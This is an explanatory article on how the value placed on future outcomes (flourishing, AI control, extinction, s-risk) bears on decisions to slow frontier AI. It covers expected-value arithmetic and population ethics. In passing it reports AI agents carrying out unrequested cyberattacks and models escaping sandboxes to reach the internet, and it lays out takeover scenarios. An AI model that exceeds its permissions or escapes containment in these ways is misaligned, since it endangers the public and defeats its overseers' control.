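# Valuing long-term futures in decisions about slowing advanced AI

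## Slowing AI as a choice among uncertain futures

A slowdown of advanced AI is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies and governments develop the most capable ("frontier") systems. Most of the argument about slowdowns is about how likely AI systems are to escape human control and how much safer they would be after another year of research. Deciding whether to slow down also requires judging how good or bad the possible futures would be. These judgments include whether human extinction is worse than a world in which machines rule over living people, and how much humanity would lose if it never built superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to rank such futures and sometimes to assign them numerical values. These values are contestable, and changing them can turn a case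 for delay into a case against it.

In the second half of 2026 the leading companies faced this choice in practice. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks in July that nobody had asked for. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month OpenAI stopped training its strongest models because a research model had reached the internet through a faulty configuration. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 30 November Amodei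 announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's announcement, argues for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people.

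### Pauses, slower progress and bans

The word "pause" covers very different things in this debate, but in its strict sense it means a full stop for a limited time. OpenAI's suspension came close to that, though it applied only to that company's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to set teams of AI agents against its own restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, broke out and reached the live internet, and the company made specific repairs before it resumed training. Outside confirmation is more limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the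 company's patches for those.

Anthropic's delay is a slowdown rather than a pause. No incident prompted it, and smaller-scale research continues inside the company, making up for some of the lost time. UA.News also reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security work by January.

Amodei's wider proposal is longer and looser than either. He would let companies keep training models, but wants them to take adequate time to align each one (make its goals and behaviour match what its makers intend) and safeguard it, with outside evaluators confirming this. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed the call too, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies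 could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a different policy, because a laboratory that withholds its best system can still use it to build the next one, and AI that builds AI was the first of Amodei's two worries.

One option is an indefinite ban. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to outlaw superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full stop of any length infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, OpenAI proposes something between a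 slower pace and a ban. The proposal would cap how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, and raise the cap as safety methods improve and companies demonstrate adequate safeguards.

These policies call for different value judgements. A stop of a few weeks leaves every future reachable and shifts the odds among them a little. A ban that holds rules out all futures with superintelligence, the best along with the worst. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how good a world without superintelligence would be, while the case for an 11-day pause hardly does, so one person can want the pause and oppose the ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that giving up superintelligence for good would be a catastrophic mistake. He also expected that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would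 kill everyone, and he thought it sane to delay until researchers had solved alignment.

### The outcomes and where they overlap

Six kinds of outcome cover most of what people hope for or fear from superintelligence.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Flourishing future | The reference good outcome: a very long future of excellent lives, whose course people still decide. It scores 1 in the examples below. |
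| Posthuman future | Enhanced humans, uploaded minds (human minds copied onto computers) or digital minds make up most of the population, and people chose to create or become them. |
| AI-controlled future | AI systems, not humans, permanently decide what happens, with humans alive or dead. |
| Extinction | All humans die, whether or not AI or other minds live on. |
| Large-scale suffering | Suffering occurs on a scale far beyond anything in history. The usual name for the risk of this is "s-risk". |
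| No superintelligence | Humanity never builds it, from choice or from inability. |

A broader term, existential catastrophe, takes in extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential.

The definitions overlap, most awkwardly those of AI control and extinction. AI systems that seize power might kill everyone, keep humans alive in misery, or make them richer than they are now. Humans can also die out with no AI in charge afterwards, for instance in an engineered pandemic. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, an online post that sorts the possible results of AI into twelve classes, handles this with thresholds. The post counts AI as having taken over once it controls the planet's resources and humans cannot regain control. It counts the takeover as killing everyone if the population falls by more than 99.9 per cent in the following century. Nearly eight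 million of eight billion people could still be alive then, so the post's class "everyone dies" is a little wider than strict extinction, although the author expects the decline to continue in most such worlds.

Posthuman futures differ from AI-controlled ones in whether people chose them. A galaxy full of digital minds is a posthuman future if people decided to create those minds or become them, and an AI-controlled future if AI systems made that decision without them. This distinction will blur in practice. A reader of the endgames post suggested that *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story in which an AI moves people into a simulated world that it runs for their satisfaction, could be classified as a benign takeover, a tyranny, the death of everyone or an s-risk. The physical facts are the same under all four labels, but readers disagree about whether the people in the simulation survived and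 whether their consent was meaningful.

Large-scale suffering could occur under almost any ruler. AI systems could cause it, and so could humans who carried something like factory farming to other planets. Never building superintelligence also leaves open how the future turns out, since humanity might flourish for millions of years or destroy itself in a nuclear war. Soares doubted that humanity could avoid ever building it unless civilisation collapsed into a permanent dictatorship hostile to technology, so to discuss the scenario he had to imagine that some outside power kept blocking the invention.

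None of this is a problem in conversation, but a calculation must count every possible world exactly once. In the arithmetic below, "AI control" includes worlds that AI systems run after all humans have died, and "extinction" covers only worlds in which all humans die and no AI systems run the world afterward. A different division would work just as well, as long as the probabilities and the values both follow it.

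### Probability and value

Common ways of talking about AI confuse how likely an outcome is with how good it is. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents had to decide for themselves what was similarly bad. Two people could agree on how likely humans are to live under benevolent machines, yet report different probabilities of catastrophe because one thinks that life would be tolerable and the other thinks it would be dreadful.

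Expected value keeps the two quantities apart and then combines them. One lists the outcomes so that exactly one of them will come about, multiplies the value *v* of each by its probability *p*, and adds the products:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

The option with the higher sum is better. By this measure, a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is as bad as a 20 per cent chance of losing half.

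Each option needs its own set of probabilities, since the point of slowing down is to change them. Amodei complains that people have long imagined building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he finds even the best current practice woefully inadequate for superintelligence. They disagree about how much careful work changes the probabilities, and neither position depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. A year of such work would make those outcomes much less likely if Amodei is right, but would reduce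 their probability much less on Mowshowitz's view.

Some people argue for slowing down without estimating either quantity. A Financial Times column, which The Irish Times ran as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, calls a slower pace the rational response to risks that are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. The columnist describes three possible outcomes: the fears prove exaggerated, a survivable disaster frightens governments into strict regulation, or a catastrophe happens and regret comes too late. He adds that the argument does not require believing in extinction, because rogue agents in control of large parts of the internet would be bad enough. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it still depends on a comparison of values. It assumes that the harm in the third case would be so much greater than the harm from a needless delay in the first that the exact odds hardly matter.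 People dying of diseases they expect AI to cure may dispute that.

### How gambles turn preferences into numbers

A ranking puts outcomes on an ordinal scale, which gives their order and nothing more. Expected value needs a cardinal scale, on which the distances between outcomes also have a meaning. It is fair to ask what such distances could be when the things compared are entire futures. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, define them through gambles. On their rule a future X is twice as good as a future Y if a 50–50 gamble between X and extinction within a few hundred years is exactly as good as Y for certain. With extinction at 0, this gives

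0.5 × *v*(X) + 0.5 × 0 = *v*(Y), and so *v*(X) = 2 × *v*(Y).

Other odds work the same way. Suppose flourishing scores 1 and extinction 0, and someone has to choose between a guaranteed AI-controlled future and a gamble that leads to either flourishing or extinction. If they would take the gamble whenever the chance of flourishing was above 30 per cent and refuse it whenever the chance was lower, the AI-controlled future is worth 0.3 to them.

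The method also covers outcomes worse than extinction, which get negative scores. Suppose someone finds extinction exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of flourishing and a 10 per cent chance of some terrible future S. Then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *v*(S) = 0, and *v*(S) is −9. A person who would refuse the gamble until the chance of S fell to 1 in 1,000 implicitly scores S at −999.

The zero point and the unit of such a scale are conventions. Extinction need not be 0 and flourishing need not be 1, just as the freezing point of water need not be called 0 degrees. Multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves all choices between gambles unchanged, but it can change whether one future scores twice as high as another. A day at 20 °C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50. Changing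 the scale does not affect the ratio between two differences. If the step from extinction to AI control is three tenths of the step from extinction to flourishing, it is three tenths on every permissible scale. So the claim that one future is twice as good as another depends on which third future is set to zero, and MacAskill and Moorhouse make that explicit by putting extinction into their definition.

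Their rule assumes that a gamble is worth its expected value. Someone who prefers Y for certain to the 50–50 gamble may think Y is more than half as good as X, or may dislike staking the human future on a coin toss, and the rule treats both attitudes as a high value for Y. Ordinary judgement is also unreliable when the stakes are this large. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves feel drawn to a guaranteed, pleasant utopia over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but they reject that feeling as mistaken, as part of a longer argument that near-best futures are hard to reach. A score obtained in this way records a considered preference and is not a measurement like a thermometer reading.

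### Two attempts at a ranking

The endgames post shows what a ranking looks like when its author tries to leave nothing out. He builds a tree of yes-or-no questions: whether a major catastrophe strikes, whether anyone creates superintelligence, whether AI takes over, whether more than half of the people in the resulting world would rather be alive than dead. He then ranks the end points by personal preference, from best to worst:

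1. Aligned superintelligence under a few firms, with society choosing its values and with regard for animals and possibly for AI itself
2. Superintelligence spread among many people and groups
3. No superintelligence
4. Aligned superintelligence that benefits only humans
5. Superintelligence that obeys only the company or government that made it
6. Misaligned AI that does not take over
7. AI takeover with good results for humans
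8. AI tyranny, with humans alive but worse off than today
9. A major catastrophe, with or without AI, from which technology has not recovered after a century
10. Everyone dies
11. AI takeover that leaves humans preferring death ("S-risk")
12. AI that sets out to maximise human suffering ("Hyper risk")

Versions of AI control take at least five places in the post's ranking, from seventh to twelfth, and two of them rank below the death of everyone. That spread is reason enough to distrust any single verdict on AI control. The post's definition of s-risk depends on whether most people would rather be dead, whereas the usual one depends on whether the suffering exceeds anything in history.

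The author admits that the classes are broad enough to overlap in value, so a good world from a lower class may beat a poor one from a higher class. He is least sure where to put number 6, and a reader doubted that AI with the wrong goals would refrain from taking power for long. The same reader pointed out that number 9 is an event rather than a lasting condition, since a shattered civilisation may recover and end up anywhere else on the list. The list also assumes that the future settles into a stable state. The author defends this by suggesting that science may approach its limits within a century or two and that a ruling superintelligence would probably hold its values steady, but in the discussion he makes only the weaker claim that the classes describe conditions likely to dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium. He also concedes that people living under numbers 7, 8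 or 11 might find it very hard to tell which one they were in.

The ranking is sometimes thinly justified. Number 4, a superintelligence that serves humans alone, ranks below a world without superintelligence because many of its versions would keep institutions such as factory farms. Yet a world without superintelligence would inherit factory farms too, and the author gives no reason to expect it to close them sooner. A reader who cares little about farm animals could swap the two, and the list would then no longer favour abstaining over number 4.

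Soares's 2022 essay takes the opposite approach. It first defines seven levels of value and then gives odds for each under a given scenario. The levels are largely the work of Rob Bensinger, who edited and expanded the essay. The last column of the table shows Soares's odds, converted to rounded percentages, for a scenario in which humans never build superintelligence or radically enhance their own minds and no alien civilisation ever overpowers them.

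| Level | Meaning | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about | 14% |
| Weak utopia | More than 5% is lost, but the result is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
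| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 |

Soares applied the scale to four scenarios. Humans with aligned superintelligence do best, followed by humans without it, a random alien species that takes over the reachable universe, and misaligned AI. He expects misaligned AI to produce a universe of "molecular squiggles", worthless structures that nobody is there to experience, so he puts most of the probability for that scenario on the fifth level. He gives strong dystopia less than half a per cent in all four scenarios. He calls all these figures rough, unstable and off the cuff. When a reader asked in the comments whose idea of value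 they were supposed to measure, the answer was that readers should use their own.

The essay also shows that a set of levels can hide large differences in value. In the case in the table, a future without superintelligence, the two utopias together get 82 per cent, yet Soares considers that future a huge tragedy compared with what was possible. Both can hold because weak utopia covers everything from 94 per cent of the achievable value down to some fraction that could be minute, and the label does not show where in that range a given world falls.

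Soares's figures can be used to check his stronger claim, that renouncing superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude" worse. He gives humans without superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of their part of the universe, because he expects aliens or alien AI to overpower them otherwise. If they keep control, he gives them a 14 per cent chance of a strong utopia, which has at least 95 per cent of the potential value. This outcome alone contributes an expected value of about 2.6 per cent of the potential. Setting aside the small chance of dystopia, the expected loss is therefore at most a factor of about 40, which is large but at the low end of what "orders of magnitude" suggests. The check is possible only because strong utopia, unlike the other levels, has a minimum stated as a share of the potential value.

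### Why the order alone cannot decide

There is a good deal of agreement on the broad order of outcomes. Soares ranks aligned superintelligence first, a world without superintelligence second, and misaligned AI in charge last. The endgames post has the same order, with these outcomes in first place, third place, and seventh to twelfth place respectively. OpenAI has publicly committed itself to the second half of this order. Republic World quotes the company as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. People who share this order can still reach opposite conclusions about a delay.

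In a simplified case with three outcomes, flourishing has value 1, AI control has value *a*, and extinction has value 0. A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, which lowers the probability of AI control by 3 percentage points. The probability of flourishing rises by 2 points. The probability of extinction rises by 1 point, because the world spends longer exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics without whatever protection superintelligence might have brought. The starting probabilities in the table are invented, but they don't affect the difference in expected value between the two options.

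| | Without delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing (value 1) | 50% | 52% |
| AI control (value *a*) | 40% | 37% |
| Extinction (value 0) | 10% | 11% |
| Expected value if *a* = 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| Expected value if *a* = 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.853 |

The delay gains 0.017 when *a* is 0.1 and loses 0.007 when *a* is 0.9, although both valuations rank flourishing first, AI control second and extinction third. This reversal doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit. If extinction scores 50 and flourishing 150, the two valuations put AI control at 60 and 140, and the delay gains 1.7 points under the first and loses 0.7 under the second.

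Ranking the futures from worst to best would be enough to judge the delay if it only moved probability upwards. If all 3 percentage points had moved from AI control to flourishing, the gain would be 0.03 × (1 − *a*), which is positive for anyone who prefers flourishing to AI control. But only two points move up, each gaining 1 − *a*, while the third moves down from AI control to extinction and loses *a*. The delay therefore raises expected value only if *a* is below two thirds. At 0.1, the two gains easily outweigh the loss, but at 0.9 an AI-controlled future is already nearly as good as flourishing, so the gains are too small to make up for the loss.

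## What is lost if humanity dies out

A scale that sets extinction at 0 and flourishing at 1 is enough for comparing gambles among futures. But a delay also does harm, for example through deaths from diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Weighing that harm against a lower risk of extinction requires knowing how many lives the difference between 0 and 1 is worth, which depends on what makes extinction bad. If humanity dies out, more than eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, many of them dying in pain and terror, and no one lives after them. Almost everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people would also be a loss.

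### Dying out and being gone

On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in bringing it about. The absence of later people adds nothing, because nobody is left to miss out. On a further-loss view, that absence is also bad, and often much worse than the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, usually because of how much people suffer or how much they harm animals and nature.

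Suppose a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone within a few weeks, using drones and engineered pathogens, and nothing of value takes humanity's place. Whether AI successors might be worthy heirs is a separate question. Nearly all holders of the three views would condemn the killing. An equivalence theorist can point to eight billion deaths and to the added misery of victims who know that no friend, child or project will outlast them. A further-loss theorist would agree but consider these harms the smaller part of the tragedy. Most pro-extinctionists reject killing; the philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only through people ceasing to have children. These pro-extinctionists would call the massacre an atrocity but still prefer the empty world after it to the inhabited one before it. Those who care mainly about nature might not, if the machines went on to strip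 the planet.

The disagreement is sharper if nobody dies early. Suppose the AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, and the last human dies peacefully 120 years later. An equivalence theorist has no objection, a further-loss theorist sees a disaster almost as great as the massacre, and a pro-extinctionist welcomes the outcome. Equivalence theorists are divided over an instant, painless killing that nobody saw coming, because they disagree about whether death harms a person who never experiences it.

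Other losses need not depend on how many people would have lived. Some philosophers regret that science would remain unfinished, that music and friendship would disappear, or that the universe might lose its only beings capable of acting on moral reasons. Such losses can make extinction much worse than the deaths alone, but the astronomical figures in this debate come from counting future lives.

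### What people judge when asked

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because humanity could recover from the 99 per cent war.

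Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to 1,251 people in Britain. They lowered the smaller death toll to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 per cent dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order then chose which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead or from 80 to 100 per cent. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Each participant saw one of five randomly assigned versions of the question. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

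| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the plain question were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37 per cent on the plain question to 77 per cent with the happy future. Among 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, the share was 86 per cent on the plain question.

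Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long run, and that with more reflection they might come to see extinction as uniquely bad. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is less certain because the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived and none otherwise, without a matching reminder about the victims. The results show that the long run matters to people once they think of it, but people might reach a different answer after weighing everything.

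Participants also need to think the further loss from extinction is very large before they should choose the második step in the plain question. If badness is proportional to deaths, the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent is as bad as the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity, while the step from 80 to 100 per cent is as bad as the deaths of 20 per cent plus any further loss. A participant should therefore choose the second step only if the further loss seems worse than the deaths of 60 per cent of humanity, which is over four billion people. Someone who thought it as bad as two billion deaths would fall outside the 23 per cent despite believing in a further loss, and someone inside the 23 per cent might think it as bad as five billion deaths rather than trillions.

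Newer surveys suggest that many people hold a moderate view of this sort. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 66 to 70 per cent of participants in three samples from the US and China called extinction within a century bad, while most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the dying. Yet a US sample ranked reducing extinction risk sixth of eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by stakes did not raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction.

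### The argument from the size of the future

The case for giving extinction far more weight than most people do has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, vastly many people could live in the future.
2. Most of their lives would be good.
3. A good life makes the world better, whoever lives it, even if that person would otherwise never have existed.
4. A life counts for as much in a million years' time as it does today.

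If all four hold, the good lives that extinction prevents far outweigh the lives it cuts short.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives numbers for the first premise. If humanity lasts another million years, a typical span for a mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) people are still to come, more than 12,000 for each person now alive. Space settlement and digital minds could raise the total to 10⁴⁵. The paper's main estimate is 10²⁴, an average over possible futures. Even a small chance of an enormous future raises such an average, and critics dispute whether tiny probabilities of vast benefits should drive decisions.

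"The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future (roughly, everything more than a century away) and do most of their good there. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. The paper uses mosquito nets as a comparison, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

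On the cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future lives, looking for the remaining large asteroids would save 0.00003 lives per $100 and preparing for pandemics would save 0.02, both fewer than malaria nets save. Spending on AI safety would save 100 lives per $100, but this depends on guesses that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion, well spent, would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. The expected benefit of an action is the size of the future multiplied by the action's effect on the odds of survival, so that effect has to be estimated for a pause in AI development as well as for a research grant.

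The fourth premise, that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, matters as much as the number of people. Economists often discount later benefits, partly because later people may be richer or may never exist. Those are reasons to adjust the forecast, but pure time preference counts a life for less merely because it comes later. Most moral philosophers reject this, since a headache in the year 3000 will hurt as much as one today. Ten billion lives per century is 100 million per year. At a pure discount rate of 1 per cent, an endless stream of that size is worth only ten billion lives today (100 million divided by 0.01), little more than the present population. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument.

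### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace, even though delay reduces the number of people who will ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them forgoes more than ten trillion lives. But the future could last billions of years, so a delay would remove only a tiny fraction of it, whereas an existential catastrophe would remove nearly all of it. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

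A short calculation confirms the figure. Suppose that an advanced civilisation would produce value at a steady rate until a fixed date *T* years from now, and that humanity has a probability *p* of reaching that stage. Going ahead at once has an expected value of *pT*. Waiting *d* years and gaining one percentage point of safety has an expected value of (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*). Waiting is better if

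*d* < 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

The limit is tightest when *p* is 0.99, because the extra percentage point then makes success certain. In that case, the longest worthwhile delay is 1 per cent of *T*, or ten million years if *T* is a billion years. A longer *T* or a lower *p* would allow a longer delay. For example, if *p* is 0.5 and *T* is a billion years, the limit is nearly 20 million years. Bostrom's figure is therefore correct on his assumptions, and even cautious.

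The formula doesn't include the number of people around each star, so doubts about digital minds or crowded galaxies don't affect the ratio. The ratio does depend on how long the future lasts. In the tightest case, one percentage point is worth a delay of 10,000 years if value runs out after a million years, and ten years if it runs out after a thousand. With a pure discount rate of 1 per cent, one percentage point is worth about one year, however long the future lasts.

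On Bostrom's assumptions, a one-year pause in AI development would be justified if it reduced existential risk by one part in a billion. Lost time is therefore almost never a reason against a pause, but added risk can be, because the net change in risk is what matters. If nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers carried a combined risk of 0.1 per cent per year that superintelligence would remove, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. To be justified, the delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than that. A pause that became a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. People now alive might not survive a long delay, which is why Bostrom treated their interests separately in 2003 and returned to the trade-off in 2026.

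### Whether it is good to create happy people

The claim that a new happy life makes the world better is the most disputed of the four premises. Many people believe that having a child doomed to constant agony makes the world worse, but that choosing not to have a happy child does not. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. If it is right, preventing trillions of happy lives does not make extinction any worse. Some critics conclude that it would even be better for humanity to die out, since a few future people are bound to be wretched and the happiness of the rest would count for nothing.

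In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) argues that the bleak conclusion does not follow. He starts from John Broome's puzzle about what it means for a new happy life to be neutral. It can't mean that the world is exactly as good with that life as without it. Otherwise, adding Ben with a welfare of 5 and adding him with a welfare of 6 would both be as good as not adding him, and so as good as each other, although Ben is better off with 6. So a world with an extra happy person must be incomparable to the world without that person, meaning it is neither better, worse, nor equally good. This incomparability has an odd effect on everything else of value.

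| | Ada's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is never born | 5 | – |
| Ben has a poor life | 6 | 1 |
| Ben has a good life | 5 | 5 |

The world in which Ben has a good life is no better than the world without him, because Ada fares the same in both and adding Ben is neutral. But the world in which Ben has a good life is better than the one in which he has a poor life, since it contains more welfare, equally shared. The world in which he has a poor life therefore can't be better than the world without him, even though Ada gains and Ben's life is still worth living. Adding a neutral life cancels Ada's gain here, and it can cancel losses in the same way. For example, a world with both Ada and Ben at welfare level 4 is not worse than a world with Ada alone at 5.

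People who accept the asymmetry need not welcome extinction, because happy lives can cancel the badness of wretched ones. But they also have trouble calling survival better, because happy lives can also cancel whatever good would come from art, science or the continuation of the species. Leaving aside the deaths extinction would involve, they may have to treat extinction and a flourishing future as incomparable. The two futures then cannot be placed on a common cardinal scale, unless they are scored only by how they affect people alive now.

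Benatar's case against having children has a similar flaw, in Mogensen's view. Benatar holds that a person who is never born benefits by avoiding pain but loses nothing by missing pleasure, so any life containing some pain is worse than never existing. He accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be neither better nor worse than never existing. But a life with great joy and one mild pain is surely better than that life of mild pleasure, so it can't be worse than never existing.

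Counting only effects on particular people also runs into the non-identity problem. Parents who conceive a month later have a different child. A pause in AI development would change people's jobs, homes and marriages, and after a few generations it would have changed who exists. Suppose that without the pause, AI systems end up ruling over people whose lives are poor but worth living. None of those people could complain that there was no pause, because they would never have existed if there had been one. On a narrow person-affecting view, which compares futures only when the same people live in both, their future is no worse than one in which different people have splendid lives.

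Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible. They point to wider person-affecting views, which pair people in one future with people in the other and compare their welfare. On such views, AI safety still matters for the far future because an AI takeover could leave a huge population whose lives go well or badly. This reply works only if someone exists after the takeover. If misaligned AI fills the universe with Soares's worthless squiggles, there is nobody to pair, and even a wide person-affecting view gives little weight to anything beyond the people who die.

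### Other ways of adding up lives

The simplest theory that accepts the third premise is the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare. Its best-known drawback is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Ten trillion people with 0.2 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks the larger population as better. The two main alternatives avoid this result. On a critical-level view, each life adds its welfare minus some threshold, so a mediocre life makes the world worse. On the average view, the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives.

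The choice between them changes how good survival is. Suppose that 100 people have existed so far, each with a welfare of 5, and that survival would bring 900 more. Those 900 would each have a welfare of 8 in a rich future and 2 in a meagre one. The figures below show how much value survival adds, and they can be compared only within a row.

| Theory | Rich future | Meagre future |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | +7,200 | +1,800 |
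| Critical level of 3 | +4,500 | −900 |
| Average view | +2.7 | −2.7 |

A meagre future is worth having only on the total view. Doubling the number of newcomers in the rich future doubles its value on the total view but raises the gain in the average only from 2.7 to about 2.8, so the size of the future hardly matters on the average view.

Mogensen shows that these results become stranger once animals count. Humans have displaced enormous numbers of wild animals. If those animals' lives were slightly good, the total view might imply that a planet full of them is better than a smaller number of flourishing humans, which is another form of the repugnant conclusion. With a positive critical level, most animal lives probably fall below the threshold, so the destruction of wildlife counts in humanity's favour. The average view compares future people with everyone who has ever lived, most of them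 wild animals. If those animals' lives were bad on balance, even a future of somewhat unhappy people would be an improvement because it would raise the average. Mogensen treats several of these conclusions as surprising or disturbing.

If equality matters and each unequal pair of people makes the world worse, more people will bring more inequality, which counts against survival. Perfectionists, who value excellence in art, science and other pursuits, may care about the average level of excellence and so prefer a short, brilliant history to a long, comfortable decline. Conservatives in the philosophical sense want to preserve what is already valuable, and some count humanity among the things worth preserving. That would explain why many people want the species to continue without wanting it to be as numerous as possible. Mogensen doubts that conservatism settles the matter, since humans have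 destroyed so much that a conservative would want to keep.

These theories differ most, for decisions about AI, in the value they place on reducing the risk of extinction. On an equivalence view, and assuming that death harms those who die, a reduction of one percentage point is worth 80 million lives, or 1 per cent of the eight billion people now alive. On the total view, if there are 10¹⁴ good lives to come, the same reduction is worth a trillion lives. A delay that held back medical progress might cause 80 million deaths, enough to cancel the benefit on the equivalence view, but it could not cause the trillion needed to do so on the total view.

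## What a delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, a delay of 15 or 16 months would mean 80 million more deaths. On the equivalence view, preventing that many deaths is worth as much as cutting extinction risk by one percentage point. So the length of a delay matters a great deal on a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive.

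Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He considers only the length and quality of their lives, leaving out digital minds and future generations. His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" counted future generations and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He now compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient whose severe heart disease will otherwise kill him. He thinks this fits better than the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

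### The highest risk worth taking

The simplest version offers two options, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. If the risk stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by it, so a risk of 2.5 per cent a year means 40 more years on average. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after, and let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives the higher quality-adjusted life expectancy if

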